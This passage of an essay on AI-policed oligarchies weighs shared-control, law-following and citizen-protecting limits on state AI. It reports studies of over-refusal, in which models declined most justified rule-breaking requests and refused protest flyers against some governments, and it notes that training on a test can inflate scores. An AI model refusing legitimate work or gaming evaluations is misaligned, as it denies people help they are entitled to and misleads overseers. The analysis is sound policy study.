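A dictator could try for the same permanence by ordering his AI to follow his recorded wishes after his death. Lock-in does not require shared control, then, but shared control might make it more tempting. A dictator who fixes the rules gives up the freedom to change them, whereas council members who distrust each other have a reason to want them fixed, because any amendment could come at their expense. If changing the AI takes unanimous consent, a rule that all five come to regret could survive because they cannot agree on a replacement.

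A group of founders may also agree on fewer rules than a single founder would impose. Five people with different religions and business interests might fix only who holds the seats and how votes count, and leave everything else open. New members would bring new opinions, and some might want elections.

The AI could also close off that route if the founders let it vet candidates for loyalty to their aims. Franco chose Juan Carlos himself and misjudged him. An AI that had analyzed decades of a candidate's messages, friendships and purchases might not make that mistake.

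## AI that owes duties to citizens as well as to the ruling body

Shared-control AI checks only whether enough members of the ruling body approved an order, so it does not protect a crowd that all the members agree to attack. Two further limits might help, though both are easy to confuse with shared control. The AI could refuse any order that breaks the law, or it could refuse certain acts against citizens no matter who orders them.

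### Three designs and three orders

Suppose the five-member council gives its machines three orders: arrest one of the five, disperse a peaceful march, and enforce a unanimous decision to cancel the next election. The table shows how an AI with only one of the three limits would respond to each.

| Order | Obeys the collective body | Obeys the law | Refuses listed acts against citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
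| Arrest a rival council member | Obeys a valid vote | Obeys if there are legal grounds, such as a warrant | Obeys, unless the arrest punishes peaceful opposition |
| Disperse a peaceful march | Obeys a valid vote | Depends on whether the law protects the march | Refuses |
| Enforce the cancellation of an election | Obeys | Refuses until the council lawfully changes the law | Refuses |

An AI that obeys the law may not be under shared control. If the law puts the interior minister in charge of the police, the machines would carry out the minister's lawful orders without consulting the other four members. A list of forbidden acts doesn't ensure shared control either, since one person could still use the machines for anything not on the list.

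The list also requires the AI to judge facts for itself, such as whether a march of ten thousand people is still peaceful when twenty of them throw stones. Suppose the council orders the machines to clear 1,000 crowds in a year, of which 100 are peaceful. If the AI recognizes 90% of the peaceful crowds and mistakes 5% of the violent ones for peaceful, it rightly refuses 90 orders and wrongly refuses 45. One refusal in three would leave a violent crowd alone, which would give rulers who wanted to scrap the rule many examples to cite.

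Machines that refuse orders can protect a march better than an election. Marchers only need the machines to leave them alone. In an election, the machines could refuse to arrest candidates or to guard the palace for rulers whose term had ended, but people would still have to print ballots, open polling stations and count votes.

A government could combine all three limits. The machines would then act only if enough members approved the order, the law allowed it and the list did not forbid it.

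### An AI loyal only within the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person or body it works for but would refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think a government staffed largely by such henchmen would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

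O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into computer code, the approach many earlier scholars imagined, because current models can already reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. A more capable agent could find the laws that apply to an order, keep track of amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They also want the law to place duties directly on the agents, because punishing people afterwards is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

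The idea is meant for agents that work on computers, so applying it to patrol robots is an extrapolation. A robot facing a crowd may have only seconds to decide, which is too little time to consult a lawyer.

A larger problem is that an oligarchy writes its own laws. The council could ban gatherings of more than ten people and have its machines clear the square a few hours later. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. They write with the American government in mind, and their argument is strong in a democracy because voters can replace lawmakers. It is much weaker under a closed council, where nobody outside had a say in the laws.

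AI that obeys the law could still restrain such a council, because many regimes do things they would rather not legalize. Argentina's junta kidnapped and killed people in secret and denied it, and an Argentine court later convicted several of its members of crimes including murder and torture. Machines that followed the criminal code would have refused orders to do this. The junta would have had to legalize the killings in public or find people to carry them out, and either would have made the campaign harder to deny.

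The council could also accept a rule that any law widening the machines' powers takes effect only after, say, ninety days. This would prevent a sudden ban and give opponents time to organize or leave, but it would not stop a government willing to wait.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. If the AI defers to the courts, the council can get the answers it wants by appointing friendly judges. If the AI relies on its own reading, it becomes the country's highest court, and whoever trained it has shaped its judgments.

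### What two developers tell their models about power

Some developers already give their models rules about political power. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. It treats the legitimacy of power as a judgement based mainly on process, accountability and transparency. Power is suspect if people gain it through fraud or coercion, or by getting around constitutional limits. It is also suspect if it escapes meaningful checks, so that nobody can later contest or undo it, or if it depends on concealment.

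Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which the company compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

By these criteria, the council's cancellation of the election is illegitimate, even though the vote was unanimous and public, because it gets around a constitutional limit and removes the main way for citizens to undo the council's power. The arrest of a rival is harder to judge, because it could be a purge or an ordinary corruption case. A closed council does badly on accountability even before it gives any order, since only its own members can check it. An AI that applied the criteria strictly might refuse to police such a country at all, so a closed oligarchy would probably not buy it.

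OpenAI relies less on the model's own judgement of legitimacy. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines against using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the version published on October 29, 2026, with the old one and found the red lines unchanged. Enforcing the cancellation of an election would seem to cross the red line on civic participation.

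These red lines are partly promises about what OpenAI will allow its customers to do. For most other instructions, the models follow a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this on the grounds that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society.

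OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names faithfulness to human intent as one of the five values that organize the new version. The model should point out consequences people may have overlooked and say when it disagrees. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

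Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models do not always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out OpenAI's concession that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also says that it covers only the company's mainline, general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. A model for police or military use could easily be a specialized one.

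### Whose side do present models take?

Three studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether current models defer to people in power. All three tested models that produce text, and none involved a ruling council or machines that use force.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarians, such as mass surveillance and strategic disinformation. When the requests were direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The models refused less reliably when the purpose of a request was less clear. AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human judgement.

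These results show that some developers have trained their models to refuse openly authoritarian requests from ordinary users. They do not measure deference to incumbents, because Hall did not compare the same request from a government and from its opponents. Some of his scenarios concern companies that want to target their critics. The test also leaves out people with special access to a model, such as the head of the company that makes it.

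Anthropic later began using the test to train and evaluate its own models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier results. But once a developer trains a model on a test, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to handle those scenarios. Hall wants to add more scenarios and keep them secret so that developers cannot train models on them first.

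The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines whether AI models will help citizens criticize those in power. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which all enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. They refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The Board sent every request in English from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws do not apply.

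Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of those about the permissive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none about either. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes explaining that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it fulfilled all five requests for a flyer against Donald Trump.

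Critics of some repressive governments got less help than critics of democratic ones, even when the requests came from abroad. The Board could not establish why. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or safety training may have made them cautious about putting users at risk. The two groups of countries also differ in many ways besides their speech laws.

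Some results do not look like loyalty to autocrats. Taiwan is a democracy with strong protection for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. When models agreed to give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive, often because of the danger to the user. That may be sensible advice for one person, but a restrictive government benefits if everyone follows it.

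Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that do not. They used an AI model to help write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting around a rule. The rule was fair in the control cases. In the others, it came from an authority with no right to impose it, was unjust or absurd, was applied unfairly, or allowed a justified exception.

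Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where the user had a good reason to break the rule. They still failed to help in 59.6% of these cases after excluding requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. The models were somewhat sensitive to who made the rule, helping in 32.9% of cases when the authority was illegitimate, their highest rate, and in 4.2% when the rule was fair. They discussed the user's reason for breaking the rule in more than half of the cases, but usually declined to help anyway.

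A greater willingness to help did not mean better judgement. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the cases where there was a good reason to break the rule, but also in a third of the cases where the rule was fair.

This is evidence of deference to rules in general, but only weak evidence of deference to governments, because the illegitimate authorities in the study included schools and workplaces that had overstepped their powers as well as national governments. One model refused to help a journalist get around censorship, but it did not agree to censor anyone, and it had only the user's word that the authority was illegitimate.

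A chatbot that refuses to write a protester's flyer leaves the government with its advantage, while a police robot that refuses to clear a square lets the protesters stay. Cautious models could therefore be unhelpful to dissidents today and still make fairly safe police. But if they refuse because they respect rules as such, robots built on them would probably enforce whatever rules the council made.

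A more direct test would give an AI the same order several times, such as an order to arrest the organizers of a peaceful march, and change only who signed it. The signer could be one minister, three members of the council, all five members of the council, or a court. If the AI refused far less often when all five members signed, it would be treating agreement among the rulers as a reason to act against citizens.

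### Giving outsiders a say

Some safeguards would require the agreement of people outside the ruling group, so that citizens did not have to rely on the AI's judgement.

The council's authority over the machines could expire unless someone else renewed it. Pinochet's emergency powers lasted only six months at a time, but he could renew them without the junta's agreement. The machines could instead be designed to stop obeying the council every four years unless a newly elected assembly renewed the council's authority. If the council cancelled the election, no new assembly could renew its authority, and it would lose control of the machines it uses as police.

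The country would lose the machines too, unless they had a fallback, which could be to keep answering emergency calls and investigating murders while refusing all orders against crowds, parties and the press. Without that fallback, the rulers could tell the assembly to renew their authority or face chaos.

Each use of force against a crowd could also require a court's approval, but how much this protected citizens would depend on who appointed the judges. Suppose the council approves 94% of proposed crackdowns, as in the earlier majority-vote example, and an independent court would approve 30% of those. The chance that a proposed crackdown goes ahead then falls from 94% to 28%. If the judges owe their jobs to the council and approve 95%, it falls only to 89%. Graham and colleagues found that courts and similar constraints help democracies survive, but this may not hold in a country where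 the rulers choose the judges.

Courts also take time. The machines could act at once and stop after 24 hours unless a judge approved. That would work for a riot, but a day is also long enough to arrest every organizer of a peaceful march.

Packing an elected assembly with allies is harder than packing a court, at least while elections are free. But requiring the assembly's consent adds little protection if one party controls both the assembly and the council. Requiring some opposition members to agree would protect citizens better, but it would give a small party a veto to bargain with.

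These safeguards restrain a closed oligarchy but don't open it to new groups. For that, the council would need a rule for admitting them. Suppose five self-appointed members agree to add one elected seat every two years. After twelve years, six of the eleven members would be elected, enough to outvote the original five under majority rule. If decisions had to be unanimous, the original members would keep their vetoes and never lose control.

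A gradual schedule might frighten rulers less than an immediate election, especially if most of them are over seventy. But in the ninth year they would still have the votes to cancel it. To prevent that, the AI would have to reject any change to the schedule that the elected members had not agreed to, and the original five would have to accept that rule at the start, before there are any elected members to ask for it.

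### Why would an oligarchy protect anyone else?

A closed oligarchy has good reason to want shared control of AI, because it protects the members from each other, but also good reason to reject AI duties to citizens. A rule against attacking peaceful marchers, for example, restricts all five council members and protects people who have no vote on the council.

Council members have some interest in citizens' rights, because they may lose their seats and need those rights themselves. A member who faces a 3% chance of expulsion each year has a 46% chance of being expelled within twenty years. But the council could address that fear while conceding much less, by forbidding the machines to arrest former members and their families and leaving everyone else unprotected.

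A council that promised citizens more would still have trouble convincing them. Each of its five members could send an engineer to inspect the machines, but the forty million citizens could not. The council could announce a ban on firing at crowds but leave it out of the software, and people might not find out until the next march. This is the commitment problem again, now between the rulers and the public. Outside inspectors could help if they could test the machines actually in use and publish their findings without the council's permission.

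Citizens are therefore most likely to win such protections while rulers still need something from them. A council that depends on human soldiers, taxpayers and technicians might agree to limit its future machines in exchange for their cooperation now, but it has little reason to do so once the machines have replaced them.

Democracies have the best chance of setting these limits, because voters can demand them before anyone automates the police. A legislature could require all three kinds of limit and prevent any single party from changing them. If a small group later tried to shut others out of power, it would inherit machines that refused some of its orders. The group might replace them, but that would take time and could alert the public.

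### Who controls the limits?

Limits built into an AI also give power to whoever writes them. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the American government use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, as Hall recounts.

Hegseth's complaint raises a problem even for people who agree with Anthropic's limits, because voters did not elect Anthropic. Hall points out that the same request can describe ordinary administration or the groundwork for repression, depending on context the model lacks. A developer that misjudges such requests could block a lawful policy that most citizens support.

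A developer that can only make the machines decline certain orders is still much less dangerous than one that can command them, because it cannot use them to arrest anybody. The danger grows if the developer can also send updates, because it could then remove a refusal or add one that protects itself, such as a refusal to enforce a court order against the company.

Critics of Claude's constitution focus on this kind of control. An essay in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the document directs the model without guaranteeing users anything, and that users have no way to appeal. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes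 that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of amending it.

According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar credits Anthropic with a meaningful contribution to transparency, partly because the company openly states that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users. That priority may be acceptable in a commercial chatbot, but it would be alarming for a police force to put its own interests ahead of the public's.

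The developer of a state's AI could build in the limits without choosing them. A legislature would write the list of forbidden acts, a court would settle disputes about it, and the machines would reject any update unless both bodies had approved it. The developer would keep some influence, because it would know the system better than anyone who checked it. Free Systems therefore calls for constitutions for AI that restrain powerful people from outside the model, since a company's chief executive or an official could get around any limits inside it.

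In a closed oligarchy, the council appoints the judges and there may be no elected legislature. The company that built the machines, perhaps a foreign one, might be the only organization able to hold the council to limits that protect citizens. It could refuse to sell a version without those limits, but it would have little leverage over a council that could train its own model.
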